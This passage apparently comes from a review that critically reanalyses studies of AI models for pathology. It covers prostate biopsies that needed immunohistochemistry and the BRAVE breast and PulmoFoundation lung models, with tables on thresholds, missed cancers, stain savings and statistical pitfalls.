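| AUROC of 0.90 with 20 slides of each kind, interval 0.80 to 1.00 | The model ranks these slides better than chance | The model ranks IHC-dependent slides as well as routine ones |
| AUROC lower by 0.07 on IHC-dependent slides, interval from 0.17 lower to 0.03 higher | A fall of much more than 0.17 is unlikely | IHC-dependent cases make no difference to the model |
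| AUROC of 1.000 with five slides of each kind, bootstrap interval 1.000 to 1.000 | The true AUROC is probably above 0.55 | The model separates cancer from benign tissue without error |
| No misses among 15 cancers | Sensitivity is probably above 82% | The model can safely rule out cancer |
| 8 of 20 cancers found, interval 22% to 61% | Sensitivity is far below 95% in this subgroup | The cases are hard because the diagnosis is ambiguous |
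| F1 of 0.80, interval 0.56 to 0.93, in a subgroup with 25% cancers | The model does better than calling every slide cancer, which would score 0.40 | The model does worse here than in a subgroup with 50% cancers and an F1 of 0.90 |
| Lowest sensitivity among ten subgroups, with no correction | The subgroup is worth testing on new slides | The model has a weakness in that subgroup |
| No significant difference between subgroups, with no margin set in advance | The study did not detect a difference | The subgroups are equivalent |

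## How well does AI do on prostate biopsies that needed immunohistochemistry?

The clearest evidence comes from Blilie and colleagues, who tested a model only on slides for which a pathologist had ordered a basal-cell stain. The model separated cancer from benign tissue well in all three laboratories, and at a very low threshold for calling cancer, it missed none. Hospitals using a different AI product in daily work ordered less immunohistochemistry, but a fall in orders is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases that need it.

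### Three laboratories and 510 slides

Blilie and colleagues took consecutive cases from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway and from two Synlab laboratories, one in France and one in Switzerland. Only the Norwegian hospital had also supplied training slides, which came from other patients, so its results are internal validation.

| | Norway | France | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 99 | 49 | 75 |
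| Slides with basal-cell IHC | 234 | 112 | 164 |
| Cancer slides | 105 | 46 | 99 |
| Benign slides | 129 | 66 | 65 |
| AUROC | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.951 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

The paper does not report confidence intervals. The intervals in the table were calculated using Hanley and McNeil's formula with a logit transformation. This method treats every slide as independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

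Some of the slides were probably not very ambiguous. Of the 105 Norwegian cancers, 25 were longer than 10 mm, which gives a pathologist much more tissue to examine than three glands would. Another 65 were no longer than 5 mm, and 60 of the 105 had the lowest grade on a scale from 1 to 5.

The Swiss AUROC was the lowest of the three. The scanner is probably not the reason, because the same device scanned the French slides, on which the model did best. Ordering habits may explain part of the gap. The Swiss laboratory used IHC much less often than the French one, so its pathologists may have ordered it only for their most ambiguous slides. Differences in staining could also matter, but three laboratories are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

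### Cancers missed and stains avoided

Blilie and colleagues propose that a pathologist who is unsure about a slide check the model's score. If the score is above a set threshold, the pathologist gets a message recommending IHC, and a lower score supports a benign diagnosis without the stain. The table shows what would have happened at three thresholds if the pathologists had followed every recommendation.

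| Threshold | Laboratory | Cancers missed | Benign slides called negative | IHC avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Norway | 9 of 105 | 120 of 129 (93%) | 55% |
| 0.50 | France | 3 of 46 | 63 of 66 (95%) | 59% |
| 0.50 | Switzerland | 10 of 99 | 54 of 65 (83%) | 39% |
| 0.20 | Norway | 5 of 105 | 115 of 129 (89%) | 51% |
| 0.20 | France | 0 of 46 | 60 of 66 (91%) | 54% |
| 0.20 | Switzerland | 7 of 99 | 54 of 65 (83%) | 37% |
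| 0.01 | Norway | 0 of 105 | 104 of 129 (81%) | 44.4% |
| 0.01 | France | 0 of 46 | 47 of 66 (71%) | 42.0% |
| 0.01 | Switzerland | 0 of 99 | 34 of 65 (52%) | 20.7% |

The last column counts every negative call as a stain avoided, including wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.50, nine of the 129 stains avoided in Norway would have been on cancers. The paper's text gives the Swiss sensitivity at this threshold as 92.1%, but its counts (89 of 99 cancers found) give 89.9%.

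Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.01 caught five more cancers in Norway but meant staining 11 more benign slides. In Switzerland, it caught seven more cancers but meant staining 20 more benign slides.

A threshold that is safe in one laboratory may not be safe in another. At a threshold of 0.4, the model caught every cancer on the French slides and would have avoided 56% of the stains. At the same threshold, it would have missed five to nine cancers in Norway and seven to ten in Switzerland.

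The Swiss laboratory would have avoided the least immunohistochemistry, partly because it had the smallest share of benign slides, the only ones on which staining can be safely skipped. The model also classified a smaller share of the benign slides there as benign. The 95% interval for that share is about 40% to 64% in Switzerland and 73% to 87% in Norway, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Blilie and colleagues think the laboratories' ordering habits are the likely reason.

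They also ran two foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, through the same training process. These models found slightly more cancers but correctly identified fewer benign slides. Overall performance was similar, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one network.

### How safe is a threshold of 0.01?

At this threshold, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends up to 3.5% in Norway (0 of 105 cancers missed), 7.7% in France (0 of 46) and 3.7% in Switzerland (0 of 99). If the true rate is the same in all three countries, the upper limit for the 250 cancers combined is 1.5%.

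A laboratory that skips IHC on negative calls also needs to know how many of those calls could be wrong. The upper limit for the share of negative calls that are really cancer is 3.5% in Norway (104 negative calls), 7.5% in France (47) and 10.3% in Switzerland (34).

These limits assume that the slides are independent, but patients supplied an average of more than two each. If each Norwegian patient with cancer had about 2.4 cancer slides, and results from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit for the Norwegian miss rate would rise from 3.5% to about 5.7%. The correlation is a guess, but two of the most serious misses at a threshold of 0.50 did come from the same man.

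It is also unclear whether the researchers fixed the 0.01 threshold in advance. The plan they had published for the wider project, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), required them to set any threshold on development and tuning slides and leave the validation slides untouched. Blilie and colleagues say they pre-specified the selection of patients, but they don't say this about the threshold. They report analyzing thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.01 on the validation slides, and their headline result uses the lowest.

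If the researchers chose 0.01 after seeing the scores, a sensitivity of 100% is not much of an achievement, because every test set has some threshold low enough to catch all its cancers. The upper limits on the miss rate would still hold. When researchers set a threshold just below the lowest-scoring of *n* cancers, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds *m* is at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ, the same formula used to calculate the limits. But zero would no longer be the best estimate of the miss rate, because a new cancer of the same kind would have up to a 1 in 251 chance (about 0.4%) of scoring below all 250 cancers tested.

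That is still a low rate. It is less certain that slides from a fourth laboratory would resemble these. Running the model there with the threshold already set at 0.01 would test this.

### Were the missed cancers really cancer?

At a threshold of 0.50, the model missed 22 slides that the original pathologists had called cancer. Anders Blilie, the study's pathologist, re-read them using only the H&E stain. They were mixed with 12 other slides to hide that they were the model's errors. He called 16 of the 22 atypia or "suspicious for cancer", one benign, one low-grade cancer, three high-grade cancer, and one possible ductal adenocarcinoma.

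Lars Egevad, a specialist in prostate pathology, then reviewed the slides with Blilie. They had images of the original IHC for the nine Norwegian slides, six of which showed low-grade changes. The hospital's pathologists had called all six cancer. Using the same stains, Blilie and Egevad agreed that two were cancer, one of them barely large enough to count. They called three atypical or suspicious, and one benign.

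In one slide that the two pathologists left undecided, about ten glands looked mildly abnormal. Some had lost their basal cells, but neighboring glands that looked the same on H&E had kept theirs. In another, two glands looked clearly abnormal. The pathologists strongly suspected cancer but thought two glands were too few for a diagnosis. IHC can show whether basal cells are present, but it can't provide more tissue to examine. For slides like these, "cancer" and "benign" are both doubtful labels, so a model scored against either will sometimes be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

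Blilie and colleagues conclude that most of the misses should probably have been reported as atypia or suspicion. They may well be right, but they re-read only the misses, which can hardly make a model look worse. Suppose a test set has 100 tiny foci labeled cancer, and the model calls 90 of them positive. On a second look, experts would withdraw the label from half of the hits and half of the misses. If they re-read only the ten misses, they remove five, and sensitivity rises from 90% to about 95% (90 out of 95). If they re-read all 100, they also remove 45 hits, and sensitivity stays at 90% (45 out of 50).

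The answer probably lies in between, since the foci that the model missed may be more doubtful than the ones it caught. To find out, pathologists would have to re-read a sample of the model's correct calls along with its misses, without knowing which were which. Blilie and colleagues kept the original labels in their published figures, so the review affects only how to interpret the misses. If they had dropped the four Norwegian slides that they and Egevad would not call cancer, sensitivity there would have risen from 91.4% to 95.0%.

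Missing the three high-grade cancers in crushed or folded tissue is harder to excuse, because both pathologists recognized them. The model still missed them at the lowered threshold of 0.20 and detected them only at 0.01, so its scores for them lay between those two values.

Blilie and colleagues argue that a pathologist would be very unlikely to miss these cancers, and that most patients have several slides, which gives the model more than one chance. The first argument is reasonable, but Blilie had still wanted IHC for all three slides, so a pathologist might consult the model on slides like these. The second argument is weaker here. One of the three slides had a 1 mm focus that was the only cancer in that biopsy. The other two came from the same patient, and the model missed the cancer on both.

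The group found a similar pattern in Iraq. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested the same model alongside UNI and Virchow2 on 339 slides from a hospital in Erbil. They counted an error as serious if a model classified a cancer of grade 2 or higher as benign, or graded a benign slide 2 or higher. On nine slides, at least two of the three models made a serious error.

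Blilie re-read the nine slides without seeing the earlier diagnoses or the models' output. Under the new reading, four of the main model's five errors on these slides no longer counted as errors, nor did eight of UNI's nine or six of Virchow2's seven. Blilie would also have wanted IHC for all nine slides. This suggests that the worst errors tend to occur on slides that pathologists also find doubtful, but the evidence has the same weakness as before, because nobody re-read a matching set of slides that the models got right.

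### The missing comparison with slides that did not need IHC

To learn whether slides that need IHC are harder for the model, researchers need its results on other slides from the same laboratories. *Foundation Models* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), the group's main validation, covers more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites. It compares the model with two foundation models and concludes that extensive training on prostate slides markedly reduced misdiagnosis of challenging tissue. But Blilie and colleagues note that this work did not focus on cases requiring IHC, and their own paper has no figures for slides that didn't need it.

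Muhammad Ali and colleagues summarize the earlier results from ten European sites as a sensitivity of 90% to 100% and a specificity of 87% to 97%. On the IHC-dependent slides, at a threshold of 0.50, sensitivity was 90% to 93% and specificity was 83% to 95%. The model therefore seems to do somewhat worse on these slides, or at least no better, without a large drop in accuracy. This is the closest comparison available, but it is rough because the two sets of figures cover different mixtures of hospitals and the general test sets also contained some slides that had needed IHC.

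The group already has the slides to properly compare the model's sensitivity with and without IHC. The project's plan included this comparison, and it lists 909 Norwegian test slides without IHC, 305 of them cancer. If the model found 98% of those cancers at a threshold of 0.50, its sensitivity would be 6.6 percentage points lower on the IHC-dependent slides, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 12 points. This would show that a gap exists, but not whether it is trivial or serious.

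Differences in grade would complicate the comparison. Of the Norwegian cancers without IHC, 30% had the lowest grade, compared with 57% of the cancers in the Blilie study. Researchers would need to compare cancers of similar grade and size before attributing the gap to ambiguity.

They would also need to know which slides had IHC. The plan lists 365 Swiss slides with IHC, more than twice the 164 that Blilie and colleagues used. The Swiss data tables recorded IHC by area of the prostate, so a count based on them includes neighboring slides that nobody had stained. Those extra slides would probably have made the subgroup look easier than it was.

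### Earlier work on IHC orders

In 2021, Chatrian and colleagues built a model to predict IHC orders. It agreed with the pathologist in 81% of cases, according to *Artificial intelligence tool for streamlining pathology workflow* (2021), an announcement from NIHR Oxford BRC, the research center that supported the work.

A model trained to copy immunohistochemistry orders also copies the unnecessary ones, such as orders for foci that look odd but probably benign. Such foci rarely proved to be cancer at that hospital. Blilie and colleagues wanted to change the orders, so they used a model that predicts cancer instead.

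They also discuss an earlier experiment by Eloy and colleagues, which tested whether AI makes pathologists request less IHC. Four pathologists read the same slides twice, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. All the slides had needed IHC in routine practice. The pathologists requested less IHC in the second round. But they knew that each slide had left a pathologist unsure, and in the first round they could look at any stain they requested. Blilie and colleagues point out that seeing the stains could have revealed the diagnoses before the second round.

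### CONFIDENT-P

In the CONFIDENT-P trial at University Medical Center Utrecht, Flach and colleagues tested Paige Prostate, a commercial AI product from the American company Paige, on new patients as they arrived. The trial included 237 slides from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. The researchers switched between the usual workflow and the AI workflow every two weeks rather than randomizing patients individually.

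In the usual workflow, the laboratory stained every prostate biopsy with immunohistochemistry (IHC). In the AI workflow, pathologists read the H&E slides with the AI's output and ordered IHC only when they needed it, but they had to order it for every slide on which they saw no cancer. With AI, IHC use per detected cancer was 0.55 times that of the usual workflow when counted by patient (95% interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 times when counted by slide (0.29 to 0.52). The AI workflow saved €1,700, the price of 34 stains.

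Pathologists also reported high or fairly high confidence in more of their diagnoses with AI (80%) than without it (56%). Their median reading time per H&E slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 seconds without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Much of the reduction in IHC use might have been possible without AI. The trial added AI and ended routine IHC staining of every biopsy at the same time. Pathologists who only stopped using IHC on obvious cancers would also have used less of it. Separating the two effects would take a third group, in which pathologists ordered IHC as needed but had no AI.

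The savings also don't show how well AI handles difficult cases, because they came from obvious cancers. ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes an AI workflow that skipped IHC for these cancers but still used it on slides that looked benign or doubtful. Blilie and colleagues propose skipping IHC on doubtful slides that the model classifies as benign, which CONFIDENT-P didn't test. The entry lists Paige as one of the trial's two funders.

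### Articulate Pro

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger study, Articulate Pro, which also used Paige Prostate and ran at three English teaching hospitals. It covered 1,613 cases, and specialists reported 1,049 of them with AI. The hospitals first recorded their usual practice. At two of them, pathologists then made a diagnosis without AI, locked it, and looked at the AI's output before signing the final report. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals could see the output from the start.

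IHC orders fell everywhere between the first phase and the last:

| Hospital | Cases with IHC before AI | Cases with IHC with AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) |
| B | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| C | 50 of 125 (40.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |

At hospital A, an odds ratio of 0.50 corresponded to a 38% fall in the share of cases with IHC, not a 50% fall. At hospital C, an odds ratio of 0.33 corresponded to a 48% fall.

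These hospitals ordered IHC case by case from the start, so they provide a fairer comparison than Utrecht. But the study still compares two periods, and IHC use can fall for other reasons, as it did at both American hospitals in the study of 4,477 biopsy sets described earlier. Only two of hospital C's pathologists took part in both phases. The researchers adjusted for the final diagnosis because suspicious cases need IHC far more often than others. However, pathologists made that diagnosis with AI in the last phase, so the AI may have affected the variable they adjusted for. The similar fall at three hospitals makes coincidence less likely.

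In the middle phase, the AI led pathologists to change their locked diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen of these changes were to the cancer's grade. Of the other two, one went from benign to cancer and one from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for a few glands that look suspicious but aren't enough to diagnose cancer. Panels of hospital specialists judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. No independent experts checked whether the new diagnoses were better than the old ones.

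In the case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the tiny focus and was considering IHC, but leaned toward benign and expected the AI to flag the focus if it needed staining. The AI did flag it, and IHC led to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. Browning and colleagues point out that the pathologist might have ordered the stain anyway if no AI check had been coming. Counting this case as a human error corrected by AI would therefore overstate the benefit.

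### Suspicious cases in Articulate Pro

Browning and colleagues did not report the AI's accuracy separately for cases with IHC. The closest available measure is its results on ASAP cases, which are much more likely to need the stain. They counted both ASAP and cancer as positive diagnoses, and considered a case missed if the AI flagged nothing on any of its slides.

Across the two phases with full AI results, the AI missed 15 of about 55 cases of atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), or 27%, but only 2 of about 744 definite cancers. Its overall sensitivity was still 98% because so few of the positive cases were ASAP.

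The 27% should not be read as a rate of missed cancer. Some ASAP foci are benign, and Paige had not trained the product to recognize ASAP as a separate category. Pathologists also disagree about when to use the label. At hospital A, they used it for 9.2% of cases in the middle phase and 3.9% in the last. As with the tiny foci from Norway, nobody can say how many of the 15 the AI should have flagged.

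The reference standard was also weak because it was the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing the AI's output. That output therefore contributed to the standard used to judge the AI. At the two hospitals with both phases, the AI's specificity was 66% (43 of 65 benign cases) when pathologists first decided alone, and 87% (88 of 101) in the last phase, when they saw its output throughout. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason for the difference. But chance alone would not usually produce so large a gap. Another possible cause is that the reference diagnosis depended more on the AI in the last phase.

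### Why less staining does not show accuracy

Pathologists order IHC when they feel unsure, and AI can make them feel more confident whether or not it is right. Suppose pathologists at one hospital are unsure about 100 slides, 20 of which contain cancer, and they stain all 100. With AI, they stain 60 and report the other 40 as benign. If two of those 40 contain cancer, IHC use has fallen by 40%, but sensitivity on these 100 slides has also fallen, from nearly 100% to 90%. The hospital's records would show the drop in IHC use but not the missed cancers, because nobody stained those two slides.

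Comparing accuracy on the stained cases before and after pathologists use the AI would not solve the problem, because the two groups of slides differ. The 60 slides that pathologists still stain exclude those the AI made them comfortable diagnosing without a stain. They include 18 cancers, so the share of cancer has risen from 20% in the original 100 slides to 30%.

To measure the AI's accuracy, researchers have to stain the slides it would have left unstained, or follow the patients long enough to see whether cancer appears. Blilie and colleagues could count the model's misses because every slide in their study already had IHC. In CONFIDENT-P, pathologists stained every slide that looked benign, which allowed a similar check. In Articulate Pro, when pathologists skipped IHC on a benign case because the AI result was reassuring, there was no stain to check the diagnosis against.

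## What do breast, lung and brain tumor studies show?

The main prostate study tested one diagnosis on slides that had all needed the same kind of stain. Studies of newer foundation models cover dozens of tasks, and some report separate results for cases that pathologists found difficult. In breast pathology, the BRAVE model scored about as well on difficult cases as on all cases, but most of the groups of difficult cases were too small to rule out a large drop. In lung pathology, AI helped readers most on the cases they found hardest, although chance probably explains part of that gain. A brain tumor model scored much higher than neuropathologists in a test where the neuropathologists couldn't order the stains they normally use.

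### How the BRAVE study found its difficult cases

Xu and colleagues built BRAVE by further training Virchow2 on 57,271 breast slides. Virchow2 is the general foundation model that also appeared in the prostate work. To find groups of difficult cases, they searched pathology reports for set phrases, then checked by hand that each match fit its group. A case could belong to more than one group.

| Group | Specimen | What the phrases in the report referred to |
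|---|---|---|
| Extra information needed | Needle biopsy | More IHC, or correlation with clinical findings or imaging |
| Too little tissue | Needle biopsy | Scant or limited tissue, or only a small area involved |
| IHC needed | Frozen section | More IHC |
| Deformed tissue | Frozen section | Crushing, burning, fragmentation or other deformation |
| Deferred | Frozen section | Waiting for the paraffin section |

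The manual check removes false matches but can't identify cases where pathologists had doubts and didn't write them down. The first group is also broader than cases that needed IHC, since a case with a request to compare the biopsy with a mammogram would qualify.

The share of cases identified by the phrases varied widely between hospitals. At hospital H17, 164 of 690 biopsies (24%) needed extra information, compared with 64 of 1,159 (6%) at hospital H20. At hospital H2, pathologists had deferred 84 of 150 cases (56%) of lymph nodes examined during surgery. When a phrase marks more than half of a cohort as difficult, it may reflect routine wording more than unusual doubt.

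### BRAVE's scores on difficult cases

The frozen-section tasks were closer to diagnosis than the biopsy task, which was to predict estrogen receptor status. On frozen sections, BRAVE had to find cancer in the main tumor, at the margins (edges) of the removed tissue, or in lymph nodes.

| Task and group | Positive / negative cases | AUROC in the group (95% interval) | AUROC in the full cohort (95% interval) |
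|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor status, extra information needed (H17) | 121 / 43 | 0.828 (0.757 to 0.893) | 0.829 (0.798 to 0.862) |
| Receptor status, extra information needed (H20) | 42 / 22 | 0.790 (0.668 to 0.888) | 0.835 (0.810 to 0.860) |
| Receptor status, too little tissue (H20) | 43 / 18 | 0.841 (0.724 to 0.933) | 0.835 (0.810 to 0.860) |
| Main tumor, IHC needed (H2) | 5 / 11 | 1.000 (1.000 to 1.000) | 0.998 (0.995 to 1.000) |
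| Margins, IHC needed (H12) | 14 / 23 | 1.000 (1.000 to 1.000) | 0.973 (0.948 to 0.990) |
| Lymph nodes, deformed tissue (H2 and H4) | 7 / 5 | 0.913 (0.667 to 1.000) | 0.955 (0.927 to 0.977) |
| Lymph nodes, deferred (H2) | 43 / 41 | 0.999 (0.997 to 1.000) | 0.983 (0.941 to 1.000) |

The H17 biopsies are the largest difficult group and the best evidence that BRAVE remains accurate on difficult cases, but even this comparison is imprecise. If the other 526 biopsies at H17 also had an AUROC of about 0.83, the interval for the difference would be roughly −0.08 to +0.08.

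The paper's text discusses the H17 result for this group but not the lower H20 result, which is in a supplementary table. Combining the two hospitals' results, weighted by precision, gives an AUROC about 0.015 lower on biopsies that needed extra information, with an interval from about 0.08 lower to 0.05 higher. BRAVE may well predict receptor status just as effectively on these biopsies, but a moderate drop is still possible.

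The perfect score on margins is based on 14 positive and 23 negative cases. Its interval of 1.000 to 1.000 is the artifact described earlier, which comes from bootstrapping a perfectly separated sample. With 14 pairs, the cautious lower limit for the true AUROC is about 0.81, well below the full cohort's 0.973. For the main tumor, which has only five positive cases, the same limit is 0.55.

Still, all of BRAVE's ranking errors in the margin cohort involved at least one case outside the IHC group, so the model's errors didn't coincide with the pathologists' doubts. The request for IHC was itself associated with cancer, which was present in 14 of the 37 margins in the IHC group (38%) and 12 of the other 157 (8%).

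The deformed lymph nodes form only 35 positive-negative pairs, so an AUROC of 0.913 means the model ranked about three pairs in the wrong order. A single benign node with a high score could account for all three. The result is therefore compatible with deformation having no effect or a severe one.

The deferred lymph nodes provide firmer evidence, with 84 cases and almost no ranking errors. The full-cohort counts for the tasks at H2 match the validation and test sets combined. Xu and colleagues used validation cases to tune the model and decide when to stop training, so some of these results may be slightly inflated. The margins from H12 don't have this problem because that hospital supplied no training or tuning cases for the task.

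### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compared

Xu and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores in each difficult group with those in the full cohort, and most of the differences were not significant. For the biopsies, they call this "statistical equivalence" and conclude that the model's predictive ability did not degrade.

The test compares the distributions of scores in two samples. For each score, it calculates the share of cases in each sample at or below that score, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The researchers ran it separately for positive and negative cases.

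This differs from testing whether the model is less accurate. If every difficult case scored slightly lower, the test could detect the change even though the AUROC would stay the same. A few cancers ranked far too low could reduce the AUROC without shifting the whole distribution enough for the test to detect.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that groups are equivalent, because a test on a small group can miss a large difference. For benign lymph nodes, the largest gap was 52 percentage points, but with only five deformed nodes, the P value was 0.09.

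The test also assumes independent samples, but the full cohort includes the difficult group. If that group makes up a share *f* of the cohort's positive cases, then:

**Gap from the full cohort = (1 − f) × gap from the remaining cases**

At H12, 14 of the 26 positive margins were in the group that needed IHC, so *f* is 54% and the comparison understates any real gap by more than half. The published statistic was 0.258, with a P value of 0.49. Comparing the 14 cases with the other 12 raises it to 0.56 and lowers the exact P value to about 0.02. For benign cases in the main-tumor task, the same correction lowers the P value from 0.056 to below 0.04.

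The corrected results no longer support the claim that BRAVE's scores in these groups were indistinguishable from the others, but they don't show that it was worse on cases that needed IHC. BRAVE still ranked all of those cases correctly, and the statistic doesn't show whether their scores were higher or lower than the rest. The supplementary tables for biopsies and frozen sections also contain 24 such tests, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

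### BRAVE's thresholds in new patients

A study of difficult cases can also test how a fixed threshold performs when the mix of cases changes. Xu and colleagues did this by choosing thresholds on earlier cases, then running BRAVE on new patients with those thresholds unchanged. Doctors didn't see its output, so it couldn't affect care.

For needle biopsies, the researchers chose the highest threshold that missed no cancers in an internal test set of 168 biopsies, about 27 of them malignant. They then applied it to 882 consecutive biopsies, 212 of them malignant. The model would have excluded 76.9% of the 882 from routine review, with an NPV of 0.953 (95% interval 0.937 to 0.969).

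That NPV means that about 1 in 21 excluded biopsies was malignant, or about 32 of roughly 678. Those 32 were 15% of all the cancers in the cohort, so the sensitivity of the rule-out was about 85%, although the paper describes these exclusions as safe.

Chance in the small internal test set explains some of the drop from a perfect result. With no misses among about 27 cancers, the true miss rate could still have been as high as around 10%. Choosing the threshold on those same cases also made zero misses easy to achieve.

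The mix of diagnoses also changed. The 838 biopsies used to develop and test the model appear to include only three diagnoses, whose counts add up to 838: 415 fibroadenomas (benign lumps), 290 cases of usual ductal hyperplasia (a benign overgrowth of duct cells) and 133 invasive ductal carcinomas. Of the 882 new biopsies, only 646 appear in the study's separate test on those three diagnoses. The other 236, including 52 cancers, apparently had different diagnoses.

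BRAVE's AUROC for detecting cancer fell from 0.9997 on the internal test set to 0.975 on the new biopsies. Accuracy also fell in the thyroid study when the test set included lesions absent from training. Xu and colleagues don't break down the missed cancers by type, so it's unclear how many came from unfamiliar diagnoses.

The frozen-section results show that a pooled NPV can be high even when the NPV at one hospital is low. At a locked threshold, BRAVE ruled out cancer in 1,062 of 1,994 cases from outside cohorts, with an overall NPV of 0.989. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

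| Hospital | Cases ruled out | NPV | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H4 | 853 of 1,640 | 0.995 | 4 of 567 (0.7%) |
| H12 and H16 | 93 of 181 | 0.989 | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| H15 | 116 of 173 | 0.940 | 7 of 43 (16%) |

H15 supplied 9% of the cases but more than half of the missed cancers.

The study also reports an NPV of 1.000 for distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer in new surgical specimens. Only 3 of the 156 cases were the rarer lobular type, so ruling out lobular cancer at random would have given an NPV of about 0.98.

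### Lung cases that readers found hard

Guo and colleagues used the same general approach to build PulmoFoundation, a lung model based on Virchow2. They tested it with eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, who each read 658 cases with and without AI. Half the pathologists used AI in the first round and the other half used it in the second, with a four-week break between rounds.

Pathologists had to distinguish lung cancers from metastases on biopsies, benign from malignant tissue on frozen sections, and adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on surgical specimens. They also had to work out where a tumor had started. Across all four tasks, accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it.

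The researchers then divided the cases into thirds according to how many of the same eight pathologists had read them correctly without AI:

| Third | Cases | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | Change in points | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 219 | 60.4% | 80.1% | +19.6 | 94.1% |
| Intermediate | 219 | 90.0% | 95.8% | +5.9 | 99.1% |
| Easy | 220 | 99.2% | 99.1% | −0.1 | 100.0% |

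With AI, readers improved most on the hardest third of cases and not at all on the easiest third, but regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap between these two groups even without AI.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

No pathologist read the cases twice without AI, so the study can't measure regression to the mean directly. A simple model gives a rough estimate. It assumes that each case has its own fixed chance of being read correctly, that these chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and that the eight readings are independent.

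With average accuracy set to 83.2%, this model produces thirds with accuracies of about 60%, 90% and 100%, close to the real ones. In it, 64% of a case's distance from the average would remain on a second set of eight readings, and the other 36% is luck. The hard third started 22.8 points below average, so its accuracy would rise by about 8 points on the second set even without AI.

| Third | Expected on a second reading without AI | Observed with AI | Gain left for AI |
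|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | about 69% | 80.1% | about 12 points |
| Intermediate | about 88% | 95.8% | about 8 points |
| Easy | about 94% | 99.1% | about 6 points |

On this estimate, chance explains about two-fifths of the gain in the hard third. The easy third includes some lucky first readings, so its accuracy should have fallen on a second reading. It stayed near 99%, which could mean that AI prevented errors there.

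The estimate probably overstates the role of chance. A pathologist who misreads a case will often make the same mistake again, but in the model each reading is independent of the last. The true benefit of AI was therefore probably between 12 and 20 points for the hard third, and between zero and 6 for the easy third.

When the cases are sorted in other ways, the benefit seems to vary less with difficulty than it did across the original thirds. Guo and colleagues also grouped the cases by the model's confidence, which isn't affected by chance in the readers' answers. Accuracy rose by 10.1 points where the model was least confident and by 7.5 points in each of the other two groups.

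The frozen-section task is the cleanest test on difficult cases, because all 99 cases came from reports in which the original pathologist had expressed doubt, either by using phrases such as "suspicious for" or by recommending waiting for the permanent section. Selection did not depend on the trial readings. Readers' accuracy on these cases rose from 76.8% to 88.0%.

In a separate test of the model alone on cases with such wording, PulmoFoundation and the four other foundation models all had AUROCs of at least 0.999. This is surprisingly good, given that two of those four models missed 8 and 14 of 60 malignant slides on ordinary frozen sections, at thresholds with at least 99% specificity. The uncertain cases may have been easy for models though hard for people, or the benign and malignant slides may have differed in some way unrelated to the diagnosis.

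### Why assisted readers did worse than the model alone

In the hard third of cases, the model was right on 94.1%, but pathologists who saw its predictions were right on only 80.1%. Across all the tasks, pathologists working without AI were wrong in 797 readings where the model was right. With AI, they corrected 473 of these but were wrong again in the other 324 (41%). They saw the model's prediction without its probability, so they couldn't tell a confident prediction from an uncertain one.

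The model was wrong on 15 cases, 13 of them in the hard third. When pathologists saw a wrong prediction, their final answer matched it 78% of the time, but in most of these readings they had also been wrong without AI. In the 34 readings where the pathologist had originally been right and the model was wrong, the pathologist switched to the model's answer 12 times (35%).

These numbers come from very few cases, but they show that the model's accuracy in a difficult subgroup can't be used as a measure of the accuracy of a pathologist using it. Readers rejected much of the model's correct advice and sometimes accepted its mistakes.

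### Deferring lung stains

Guo and colleagues also estimated how many IHC stains a laboratory could put off for five markers that help distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. If the model confidently predicted from the H&E slide that a marker would be positive, the pathologist could decide not to order that stain.

In a cohort of new patients, this rule would have deferred about 323 of 726 stain orders (44.5%), with a PPV of 0.966. About 11 of the deferred stains would have been negative. The task was to predict the IHC result, not to diagnose doubtful cases.

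The researchers set a minimum PPV of 0.95 for each marker in advance, but they used the new patients' own results to choose score cutoffs that met it. This guaranteed that the PPV would meet the minimum wherever such a cutoff existed. BRAVE's biopsy threshold had a perfect NPV on the cases used to choose it but 0.953 on later patients, so PulmoFoundation's cutoffs also need a test on patients whose results were not used to choose them.

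Guo and colleagues justify the lower PPV requirement for IHC by noting that pathologists read the five markers together, so the other stains can compensate for one wrong prediction. This works if the laboratory still performs the other stains. But the same rule could defer several stains for one patient, leaving pathologists with fewer real results to help them catch an error. The paper's pooled figure for stain orders doesn't show how often that would happen.

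The study's subgroups differed most clearly on another task, predicting from the main tumor whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The AUROC fell from 0.975 in the internal test to 0.849 in new patients. Guo and colleagues found that most of the errors were false positives, which were much more common in some kinds of tumor than in others.

| Tumor type | False alarms among patients without spread |
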